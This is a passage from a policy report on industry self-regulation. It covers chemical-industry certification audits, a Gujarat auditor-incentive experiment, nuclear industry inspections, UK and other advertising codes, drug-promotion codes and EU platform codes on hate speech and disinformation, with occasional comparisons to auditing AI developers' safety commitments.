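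By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. That year, the association announced that it would replace the old codes with a management system and require independent certification. Audits began in 2005, and members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and then renew their certificates every three years. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. A company could combine the process with ISO 14001 and avoid a second audit.

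In the published version of their study, Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other plants in the industry before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

Their 2013 draft shows how a simpler comparison could have misled them. After certification began, the gap between members' and outsiders' average emissions narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant. But the two groups' emissions fell by about the same percentage, which meant a larger cut in pounds for members' plants because they had emitted more to begin with. The draft did find some signs of improvement among members in 2009 and 2010, which may mean that certification needed time to work. But the economic upheaval of those years could have affected the two groups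 differently.

The draft counted a company as a member only if it was certified in both of the first two rounds. It also excluded plants that moved into or out of the programme. These restrictions make the comparison cleaner, but if audits worked mainly by driving careless companies out of the programme, the researchers would have missed the benefit.

Certification had no clear effect on safety either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. If membership had already prevented many accidents before 2005, certification also had fewer left to prevent.

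### Systems and results

The scope of the audits may explain these results. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, but not that its emissions were low or falling at any particular rate. A company that planned to cut emissions by 1% could get the same certificate as one that planned to cut them by 20%.

Chemical manufacturers had already noticed this weakness when they relied on audits of other companies. Responsible Care required them to check the companies that stored and delivered their products, and these distributors were tired of separate inspections by every supplier. In 1991 the distributors' association created its own code, and it later made outside verification compulsory. It was much stricter than the manufacturers' association. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies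 to an outside verifier and, after a 1998 vote, nine more for refusing on-site audits.

These audits could confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Dow, Shell and five other manufacturers did not think that was enough, so they negotiated an additional inspection, with a report on how staff actually unloaded the trucks. A manufacturer could use the report to decide whether to do business with the distributor, so the distributor could lose a contract over a bad result. Nash suggests that codes may be most effective when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, though she had no studies of whether the distributors' code reduced harm.

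An audit of an AI developer's safety framework could have the same weakness. An auditor might confirm that the developer has a procedure for testing for dangerous capabilities without finding out whether the tests are any good or whether the company delays a release when a model fails them.

However, checking systems instead of results cannot be the whole explanation, because ISO 14001 auditors also check systems, and some studies of that standard are more encouraging. The two that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic, by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash in 2005 and by Michael Toffel in 2006, both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash concluded that outside audits could improve compliance even if nobody published the results. But a third study, by Andrew King and co-authors, found no link between certification and lower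 emissions.

How companies came to be certified may explain some of the difference. A company usually chooses to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, and may do so because it already plans to improve. Researchers can adjust for the differences they observe, but not fully for managers' intentions. Responsible Care, by contrast, required every member to undergo an audit, including any that had joined because the label protected them.

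### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies seeking ISO 14001 certification normally choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this incentive matters.

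Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than taking and analysing the samples would typically cost, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never made.

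The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The rest continued as before.

| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
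| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the ordinary system, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from a different choice of auditors.

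The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off.

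The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. The changes probably depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a well-paid auditor could take the higher pay and still accept a bribe. The plants' response also depended on the regulator's penalties. In the Responsible Care programme, an equally honest auditor would have had no emissions limit to measure a plant against, and no comparable penalty would have followed a bad report.

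### Promises to self-police

US regulators have also given some companies more freedom in exchange for promises to monitor themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to self-policing. Regulators shifted their attention away from these companies, which then improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. But in a working-paper version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer abnormal toxic releases only at plants with good compliance records, so a regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every volunteer would have relaxed it for some plants that had not clearly improved.

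*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that plants with poor records were significantly less likely to carry out their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

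The finding about threats complicates the case for using them to get companies to sign a code, because reluctant companies that sign under threat may also be the least willing to carry it out. Officials who use threats therefore have more reason to keep checking compliance.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The US nuclear industry had both its own organisation to check plants and a regulator that could close them. Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO exchanged safety information with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, under their *Memorandum of Agreement*. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

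The history of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that such a system can still be slow. INPO concluded in December 1985 that the operating company's performance was still declining, according to the campaign group TMIA. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, according to an NRC notice, it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The notice attributes the order to the operators' conduct, so it is unclear how much INPO's earlier criticism contributed.

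INPO had more obvious influence after the shutdown. The company could not restart the plant until it had a plan that satisfied the NRC, and NRC staff considered INPO's concerns when they reviewed the plan. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote a letter about the plant's "serious performance problems", and the company forwarded the letter to the NRC. Because the NRC would decide whether the plant reopened, the company could not treat the letter as private advice, the way a Responsible Care member could treat its review.

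In the mid-1980s the NRC had no guidelines for deciding when to close a plant, and it left some plants running with problems similar to those at plants it had shut. A company with a bad INPO assessment could therefore hope to avoid a shutdown but could not be sure.

Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and described the NRC as INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox think the threat of enforcement may explain that success, but they also mention that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that government regulation limited competition among nuclear companies. A nuclear company that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose business to a careless rival. Even fewer companies make the most advanced AI models, but they compete directly for customers and have much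 more to lose if a rival spends less time on safety.

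## Wording, complaints and penalties in advertising codes

Anyone can see an advertisement, whereas outsiders can't easily see how a chemical plant runs its safety checks. Advertising codes therefore rely less on audits of management systems than on complaints about particular advertisements. The bodies that decide whether an advertisement breaks the rules often publish their rulings, and researchers have used these to study how much it matters how a rule is worded, who applies it and what the penalty is for breaking it.

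### How the UK's advertising code works

The British advertising industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write its code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to apply it. The code covers every advertiser in the country without requiring companies to sign it, so nobody can avoid a ruling by staying out. CAP consists of trade bodies, while the ASA's council decides independently whether an advertisement has broken the rules. The ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation* explains that television and radio have a separate code. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, approves major changes to that code and has contracted the ASA to apply it since 2004.

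Advertisers pay for the system through a voluntary levy of 0.1%, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign. Their agencies add it to the bill and pass it to a separate funding board. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the ASA nor the board knows which advertisers pay, so a large contributor can't expect favours. But the secrecy also makes free riding easy. The Advertising Association warns in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* that the levy depends heavily on spending through agencies, while many smaller advertisers now buy space directly.

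In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints, mostly from the public, which concerned 25,397 advertisements. It also looks for breaches itself, with a monitoring system that collects online advertisements and uses AI to flag those that may break the rules, which staff then review. The system processed nearly 60 million advertisements in 2025 and led to 68 formal rulings, or 23% of those the ASA published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*. The share of the ASA's regulatory resources spent on work that didn't start with a complaint rose from 5% in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025.

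The ASA cannot fine an advertiser or take it to court, according to a UK government case study. It publishes its rulings every week and tells advertisers to change or withdraw the offending material. If they refuse, CAP's compliance team can have their paid advertisements removed from search engines or ask social media companies to take content down. It can also require persistent offenders to submit new advertisements for approval. DWF's *ASA rulings round-up* (2024), a law firm's bulletin, calls bad publicity the main sanction. Bad publicity threatens a supermarket more than a little-known online seller.

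Public bodies with legal powers back up these sanctions. The ASA can refer broadcasters to Ofcom, which licenses them, and other advertisers to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. Trading Standards decides for itself whether to investigate, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. The ASA says it rarely needs to refer anyone.

### How many advertisements comply

The ASA's recent checks produced very different results for different groups of advertisers.

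| What the ASA checked | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements related to alcohol | Early 2025 | 96% appeared to comply |
| Influencers' advertisements on Instagram and TikTok | Published May 2025 | 57% followed the disclosure rules, up from 35% in 2021 |
| 140,000 advertisements, after rulings against airlines | April 2024 | Five did not comply |

The airline figure comes from *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Gordons. There are few airlines, all well known, and the ASA had just told them what was wrong, whereas there are many influencers, and many of them work without lawyers or agencies. A third of the influencer advertisements had no label at all.

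The figure for alcohol depends on how well the software detects breaches. The ASA's *Pulse report* explains that a language model screened every advertisement and experts reviewed the ones it flagged, so a breach that the model missed would have counted as compliance. The same trial found possible problems in 48% of the alcohol-free drink advertisements it assessed, often because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

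The ASA also reports getting 22,383 advertisements changed or removed in 2025, 34% fewer than the year before. But the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* shows that all but 399 of these, or about 98%, involved prescription-only medicines, a category that includes weight-loss injections. If the ASA had spent the year on another problem, the total could have been very different even if advertisers had behaved the same way.

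### What counts as unhealthy, and as aimed at children

Between 2006 and 2009, food companies in the United States, the EU, Canada and Australia began signing pledges to limit the unhealthy food they advertise to children. These pledges depend on how "unhealthy" and "aimed at children" are defined. If companies choose the definitions, they can keep the pledges without changing their advertising much.

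Suppose a cereal company sets its own limit of 12 grams of sugar a serving. Its best-selling cereal has 11 grams, so the limit doesn't restrict it. The company also sells a sweeter cereal, which it promises not to advertise when children make up 25% or more of the audience. A cartoon has 60,000 viewers, of whom 50,000 (83%) are children. A family talent show has 1.1 million viewers, of whom 200,000 (18%) are children. To comply, the company moves its advertisement from the cartoon to the talent show, where it reaches four times as many children. AI developers have a similar freedom when they set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

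New Zealand's advertising code for children uses the 25% threshold. *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand* (Sing, Mackay and colleagues, 2020) examined how the industry-run complaints board applied the code to 16 complaints about unhealthy food advertising between 2017 and 2019. Under the code, the board was supposed to consider whether the product appealed to children, whether the advertisement did, and how many children were likely to see it. In practice the board treated all three as requirements. It rejected 12 of the complaints and fully upheld one, while advertisers settled the other three at least partly by withdrawing the material. The board most often rejected complaints because children would not make up a large enough share of the audience.

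One advertisement in bus shelters showed a schoolboy with a packet of teddy bear biscuits in his lunchbox. On appeal, it was ruled to target the parents who would buy the biscuits. The nutrition rule set limits per serving for some products, so a small enough packet of biscuits could avoid the strictest category whatever the recipe.

The board did find the lunchbox advertisement socially irresponsible under New Zealand's general advertising code, which has no audience threshold, so a vague rule applied where a precise one had not. Vague wording is less of a problem when somebody other than the advertiser interprets it and publishes the reasons. AI companies' commitments are seldom interpreted this way.

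South Africa's industry-funded advertising regulator also asks whether an advertisement is specifically directed at children. For *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa*, Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein (2026) posed as members of the public and sent 11 complaints about nine advertisements to this regulator and three public or broadcasting bodies. They judged that none of the complaints had a satisfactory outcome on its substance. They made the test hard on purpose by including two advertisements that broke no rule and sending some complaints to the wrong body. The results are therefore better evidence of how confusing the system is for a parent than of how often the regulator decides wrongly.

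### Pledges compared with laws

The World Health Organization commissioned the largest review of such policies, *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022), which covers 44 observational studies of laws and voluntary schemes. The studies measured too many different things to average their results, so the reviewers counted how many results pointed in each direction. These counts show how often a policy seemed to help, but not by how much.

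Thirty-three studies compared children's exposure to food marketing with and without a policy in place. The counts below group the reviewers' descriptions by type of policy.

| Result for children's exposure | Laws (7 studies) | Voluntary schemes (26 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement | 1 | 2 |
| Possible improvement | 4 | 6 |
| No difference | 1 | 5 |
| Possible worsening | 1 | 10 |
| Clear worsening | 0 | 3 |

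Five of the seven results for laws were favourable, compared with eight of the 26 for voluntary schemes. Four studies that compared the two directly also tended to favour laws. The reviewers advise governments to give priority to compulsory rules.

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. All eight favourable results for voluntary schemes came from studies that compared marketing before and after the scheme began, while 11 of the 13 unfavourable ones came from studies that compared signatories with other companies. Comparisons between companies are open to selection bias, since signatories may be larger and sell more of the products that children like. For example, three studies by Lisa Powell and co-authors examined the same American pledge. The two before-and-after studies found possible improvements, while the comparison of companies found the opposite. But in a before-and-after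 study, a general decline in television advertising can look like an effect of the pledge.

Boyland and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low, the lowest of four levels. They add that the scale may underrate this kind of research, because observational studies start with a low rating and drop further when their results conflict.

Definitions seem to matter as well as legal force. Four of 14 studies found an improvement in exposure where companies wrote their own nutrition criteria, compared with seven of 14 where all companies used the same criteria for each type of food. Policies that covered only children of 12 or under had favourable results in seven of 25 studies, compared with six of eight for policies that also protected teenagers. Most of the policies that covered teenagers were laws, however, so the review can't separate the effect of the definitions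 from that of legal force.

A law can also fail because of its definitions. From 2007 to 2009 the UK phased in a ban on television advertising of unhealthy food in and around programmes that particularly appealed to children. Ofcom's evaluation found that children saw 52% less of this advertising in the slots the ban was meant to protect. Jean Adams and co-authors measured everything children watched and found no change in their exposure, because the advertisements had moved to adult programmes that many children also saw. Advertisers also changed their content, so children saw far fewer food advertisements with licensed cartoon characters, but the use of celebrities more than doubled.

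Evidence on what families buy is slightly stronger, though the reviewers still rate its certainty as low. After the UK restrictions, households with children spent £6.20 less per person each quarter on food high in fat, salt or sugar. In Singapore, families kept less unhealthy food at home after a voluntary code took effect. Boyland and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis by Kovic and co-authors, in which junk food sales per person fell in countries with government restrictions but not in those with self-regulation. Countries that pass such laws may already be more worried about obesity and taking other measures against it, so the analysis doesn't show that the laws caused the fall.

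### Who judges the complaints

The alcohol industry in Australia runs a scheme with its own code, a service that checks advertisements before publication and a panel that hears complaints, but the scheme can't fine anyone. Its management committee has three members from the alcohol industry, one from advertising, one from government and an independent chair (Martino, Miller and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*).

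The scope of an advertising code can decide a complaint whoever sits on the panel, so a rejection does not by itself show the bias towards the industry that complainants may suspect. A government agency that reviewed the rules in 2012 criticised them for focusing on what an advertisement shows and neglecting where it appears. A complaint about beer advertising during a televised football match could therefore fail under the industry's code even if the panel were fair. Measuring bias would require an independent panel to judge the same advertisements against the same code.

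The share of complaints a panel upholds is a poor measure of bias, because it depends on which complaints the panel rules on. The UK's ASA upheld complaints in full in 94% of the rulings it published in the last quarter of 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). That figure excludes another 112 complaints that the ASA settled informally. A panel that ruled on every complaint, including the hopeless ones, would uphold a much smaller share even if it were equally strict.

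Researchers have also applied industry codes themselves. Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, reviewed 14 studies of online alcohol marketing. In one of them, Brodmerkel and Carah (2013) examined the official Facebook pages of 14 major alcohol brands and found that several appeared to break the Australian industry's own codes, for example by promoting excessive drinking or by crediting alcohol with social and sexual success. An industry panel might have read the same rules differently, because people can disagree about whether a picture of friends laughing over a beer links alcohol with social success.

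Some rules need less judgement to apply, so the results are harder to dispute. In a 2014 study in the same review, researchers created YouTube profiles for users below the legal drinking age and could subscribe to the official channels of all 16 alcohol brands they tried.

### Drug promotion in Sweden and the UK

Drug companies in Sweden and the UK also follow industry codes on what they tell doctors and the public about their medicines. National regulators have delegated much of the enforcement to bodies that the industry set up. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) collected nine years of these bodies' decisions in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*.

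| 2004–2012 | Sweden | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 916 | 933 |
| Cases in breach | 536 | 597 |
| Particularly serious cases | 101 | 100 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 430 (47%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Complaints from health professionals | 68 (7%) | 370 (40%) |
| Average yearly charges, 2009–2012 | €447,000 | €765,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.014% | 0.0051% |

Swedish companies must send copies of their printed material, mailings, internet advertisements and films to an examiner, who is a physician. British companies had to send material only when asked. The British code also called for active monitoring, but hardly any took place. The Swedish examiner's monitoring uncovered 44% of the country's serious cases, so complaints alone would have missed many of them.

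But complaints in Britain revealed conduct that the Swedish system did not detect. The British system kept the names of individual complainants confidential and received 45 complaints from companies' current or former employees, while Sweden received none. The British cases included lavish hospitality and improper conduct by sales representatives, which an examiner reading advertisements would be unlikely to find. Bayer, for instance, invited health professionals to a 75-minute meeting followed by champagne and a gourmet dinner.

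The charges were small because the industry had designed them to cover the cost of running the system. In the UK they came to roughly €10,600 per case in breach. If a misleading claim earns a company an extra €100,000 in profit, a charge of that size won't deter it even if detection is certain. Some companies carried on after a ruling. Bayer, for example, continued to claim in Sweden that its impotence drug Levitra worked quickly, despite three successive rulings against it. Across the two countries, seven companies each committed more than ten serious breaches.

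Publicity might deter companies more than charges do. The British body advertises its most serious rulings in the professional press and can reprimand a company publicly or audit it. Sweden's bodies could require a company to correct its claims but had never done so. Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that self-regulation failed to deter serious misconduct and recommend larger fines, more publicity and more checking. They did not compare these companies with similar ones under direct government regulation, so their study shows that breaches were common but not that a public regulator would have prevented them.

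### What a count of breaches can show

Sweden and the UK had similar numbers of recorded breaches, although the UK has more than six times as many people. The counts don't show whether British companies behaved better for the size of their market or the British system missed more breaches.

Trends in breaches are also hard to interpret. Between 2004 and 2012 the number of Swedish breaches fell by 23%, but the number of items that companies submitted fell by 41%, so breaches per item rose by about 30%. Most of the drop in submissions came from journal advertisements, and companies may have moved their marketing to places where the examiner was less likely to see it.

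Lexchin (2023), in *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, names four things that determine the number of complaints under a code: how strict the code is, how its administrators run it, how hard they look for breaches and punish them, and how well companies comply. Outsiders usually want to know only the last. He found 47 complaints under Canada's two drug-promotion codes in ten years, while the British body received 148 in 2020. This difference doesn't show that Canadian companies behaved better, especially as none of the Canadian complaints came from monitoring by the codes' administrators.

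The count also leaves out disputes that companies settle between themselves. In Sweden and the UK, a company normally has to approach its rival before complaining, and if the rival agrees to stop, there is no case and no published report. This stops misleading claims quickly, but doctors who have already read them may never learn that the claims were wrong.

Low complaint numbers can still be politically useful to an industry. When the Australian government agency sought views on its review, the country's winemakers cited the small share of alcohol advertisements that attracted complaints as evidence that public concern was not widespread. But people may also stay silent because they don't know the code exists or don't expect a complaint to succeed. A random sample of advertisements, judged by people independent of the industry, would be better evidence of compliance than the number of complaints.

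### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that it is faster and cheaper than going to court. The ASA aims to finish a formal investigation within 60 or 115 days, depending on the case, and met its targets almost nine times out of ten in 2025, according to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*. The public waits longer. Taylor Wessing's *AQ Q3 2025* (2025) calculated that an average of 167 days passed between an advertisement's publication and the ruling in the third quarter of 2025, and by then many campaigns would be over. But most advertisers change or withdraw an advertisement when the ASA asks. The ASA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) reported that it enforced 97% of its formal investigations in the first half of the year. A court order would take longer in most cases and probably achieve little more.

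The system also costs taxpayers very little, because the industry pays for it. This lets the ASA deal with an advertisement that is merely tasteless or irresponsible, which a public prosecutor with a limited budget would probably ignore.

The strongest argument may be that an industry body can check advertisements before anyone sees them. Canada's Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board does this for drug advertising, and medical publishers have agreed not to print advertisements it hasn't screened. The board received about 79,000 submissions from 2012 to 2021. Only 12 of the complaints it received in those years concerned material it had screened, although doctors and rivals may not have noticed or reported every fault. Governments can find such checks harder to impose. Zetterqvist and colleagues note that in Sweden, screening by the medicines regulator would probably conflict with the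 constitution's ban on censorship.

Rival companies also have a reason to complain and the expertise to spot misleading claims. They brought 26% of the complaints about drug promotion in the UK, 28% in Sweden and 40 of the 47 in Canada. In Sweden and the UK, a company whose complaint fails pays the administrative charge, which discourages frivolous cases.

But rivals mainly complain about things that cost them sales. A drug company has every reason to object if a competitor falsely claims to sell a safer drug. If a snack company advertises to children through a loophole, its competitors have little reason to close the loophole because they can use it too. Lexchin argues that the real purpose of such codes is fair competition between companies, not better conduct. Complaints from rivals therefore protect consumers best when a practice harms both rivals and consumers. AI developers might readily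 report a competitor for exaggerating its test results, but would have less reason to report a lax safety standard that they all share.

### From audience shares to fixed hours in the UK

On 5 January 2026 new limits on advertising "less healthy" food and drink took effect in the UK. They remove some of the judgements that had weakened earlier rules. Companies can't choose their own nutrition criteria, because the law defines the restricted products by their fat, salt and sugar content and by category. The limits also apply whatever the size of the child audience. Television channels and on-demand services may not show advertisements for these products between 5:30 am and 9 pm, and paid online advertisements for them are banned at all times. An advertiser can no longer move a biscuit advertisement from a cartoon to an early-evening talent show.

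The ASA still handles the cases, but a statute now backs the rules. The ASA asks whether the food meets the legal definition and whether people could clearly identify it as the focus of the advertisement, according to a note by the law firm RPC, *ASA publishes first rulings on new restrictions for less healthy food*. KFC faced 28 complaints about five advertisements and won because none of the products in them was high in fat, salt or sugar, as Lewis Silkin's *Less healthy food ads* (2026) reports. The ASA cleared four brands and found two in breach in its first batch of rulings. It had issued 15 rulings under the new limits by late July, according to Browne Jacobson's *From doughnuts to delivery apps*. These rulings are too few and too recent to show whether children see less of this advertising.

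The word "identifiable" caused a problem before the limits began. Successive governments had meant to let companies advertise a brand without showing a restricted product, but lawyers advised CAP that the legislation didn't clearly allow this, so CAP planned a stricter approach. Ministers then promised to change the law and delayed the start until January 2026. The final rules exempt brand advertising and businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A large burger chain can therefore still advertise its name on television at six in the evening if no identifiable less healthy product appears.

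## Online platform codes and their conversion into law

The UK government addressed some weaknesses in its food advertising rules by putting the definitions into a statute. For online platforms, the EU and Australia have kept codes but backed them with legislation. The EU at first relied on publicity and the threat of legislation, then in 2025 brought two of its codes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. In Australia, industry associations draft the codes, but a regulator can refuse a draft and write a binding standard instead.

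| | Who can reject the text | Can a company stay out? | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform codes before 2025 | No public body has a formal veto | Yes | Bad publicity, and perhaps a new law |
| EU codes recognised under the DSA | The European Commission and a board of national regulators can withhold recognition | Yes, but the DSA still applies | A negative audit, and possibly a case under the DSA |
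| Australian online safety codes | The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator | No | Injunctions and daily fines |

### Testing how platforms handle hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct for countering illegal hate speech. They promised to review most reports of such speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that turned out to be illegal. Eight more services, including Instagram and TikTok, had joined by mid-2022.

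The Commission organised tests of the companies' progress rather than relying on their own accounts. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes these tests, which usually took place once a year for about six weeks. Civil society groups, posing as ordinary users, reported posts they considered illegal. If a platform ignored a report, the groups could send it again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports the platforms had agreed to handle separately. The groups recorded what each platform did and how quickly, and the Commission published the totals. Twelve organisations took part in 2016 and 36 in 2022.

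The table combines the Commission's figures with some from Reuters (2018) and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*.

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| Early 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
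| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 58% | 61% |

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credited the code with the early improvement. But the code was only one of several pressures on platforms at the time. The EU was threatening them with legislation, and Germany had passed its own law on illegal posts.

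The overall removal rate would still have fallen to about 64% in 2022 if each platform had received the same share of reports as in the round reported in 2020, so a change in which platforms the groups tested did not cause the later decline. Facebook received the most reports in both the 2020 and 2022 editions of the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online*. Between those rounds, its removal rate fell from 87.6% to 69.1%, and the share of reports it reviewed within a day from 95.7% to 63.8%. YouTube, Twitter and Instagram all removed a larger share than before.

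No company broke its main promise, because the code required only that platforms review a majority of reports within 24 hours. Twitter reviewed 54.3% of reports within that time in 2022 and so met the target. The average could therefore fall by 26 percentage points without any company breaking that promise. If the target had risen as the companies improved, the decline would have been a violation.

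By the time of the decline, the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, which would bind the platforms regardless of their scores. In the regulatory threat model, a company has less reason to comply with a code once compliance can no longer prevent a law. The decline is consistent with this model, but campaigners also thought the pandemic had distracted platforms from hate speech.

### What the tests could measure

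The tests measured how platforms responded to a particular set of reports, and the Commission acknowledged that they did not measure how much hate speech was online. The reported material also varied from round to round. Posts about sexual orientation made up 33% of the reports in the 2020 results and about 16% in 2022, partly because different groups were more active.

The companies also knew roughly when the tests would take place. One campaigner told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or went on holiday during the testing period. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew but doubted that it affected their behaviour. Civil society groups then ran their own tests at other times, and most platforms did worse. In one test, platforms assessed 98% of the reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but 2% in Romania. Because these unofficial tests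 covered fewer countries, some of the difference from the official results may come from where the groups were based. A larger project, which ran continuously from January 2023 and collected between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform, still found that most companies fell well short of their commitments.

Platforms removed a larger share of the posts reported by trusted flaggers than of those reported by ordinary users. The gap was 4.8 percentage points in the 2019 results and 25.4 points in 2022. Some of it may come from the method, since groups often used the trusted channel to resubmit posts that a platform had left online, and a second review can change the decision. But ordinary users usually don't get a second review, so the combined average made the service look better than it was for most people.

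A removal rate is hard to interpret even if the sample is good. Suppose groups report 100 posts, and a court would find 70 of them illegal. One platform removes exactly those 70, while another removes 45 of them and 25 of the lawful posts. Both score 70%, and a platform that removes everything scores 100%. Bukovská (2019) similarly argues in *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* that a rising rate shows only that platforms and the groups reporting posts agree more often.

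Evidence that the code reduced hate speech is even weaker. The Commission's 2019 assessment cites a study of about 175 "haters" who posted 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016 but only 7,400 in a later period. If the researchers chose these people because they were unusually active in 2016, their activity would probably have fallen anyway. Some of them may also have moved to other sites. The study had no comparison group to distinguish these possibilities from an effect of the code.

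### Removing posts without a court

Bukovská, who works for the free-expression group Article 19, objected that the code asked companies to decide what was illegal, which is normally a job for courts. It gave people no way to appeal if a platform removed their posts, and it allowed officials to press for the removal of posts they had no legal power to ban. She did not consider the code truly voluntary, because the Commission had developed it under the threat of a law. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, had walked out of the talks over their secrecy.

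The code's incentives support her concern. Leaving an illegal post online lowered a platform's score, but removing a lawful one did not and might even raise it. The Commission said it did not want platforms to remove everything, since some reported posts could be legal. It pointed out that in the 2020 results platforms had removed 83.5% of posts calling for murder or violence but only 57.8% of those using insulting words or pictures, which suggests that reviewers were exercising some judgement. By 2022 those figures were 69.6% and 59.1%, so reviewers were making less of a distinction.

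Users' appeals give a rough idea of how often Facebook made mistakes. In the first three months of 2019, it received 1.1 million appeals against removals for hate speech and restored 130,000 posts. That is about 12% of the appeals, or 3% of the 4 million pieces of content it removed that quarter. These figures include removals under Facebook's own rules, which can lawfully be stricter than the law. They also leave out mistakes that nobody appealed and rely on Facebook's judgment of its own decisions.

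Asking a court to approve every removal would be impractical, since a court that decided 1,000 cases a day would need about eleven years to get through Facebook's removals from those three months. An independent appeal after the removal is more realistic, and the DSA now lets users take disputes to outside bodies. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases by May 2026. Users can complain to the centre about posts that a platform removed or left up. The Commission's tests could check for both kinds of mistake too if the groups also reported some posts that were offensive but clearly legal.

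### The disinformation code and Twitter's exit

Much disinformation is legal, so the EU's code on it deals more with how platforms operate than with removing posts. It covers advertising revenue from false stories, political advertisements, manipulative accounts, cooperation with fact-checkers and researchers' access to data.

The first version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, from 2018, was loosely worded and left companies to report on themselves. A European Commission review in 2020 found that platforms applied it unevenly and that it lacked common indicators, which made their reports hard to compare or verify. The 2022 version was much more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 measures, many of which required specific figures. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, these reports were the only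 source of figures on how many researchers had applied to platforms for data and how many the platforms had approved. Democracy Reporting International is a campaign group and has been a signatory to the code since 2023.

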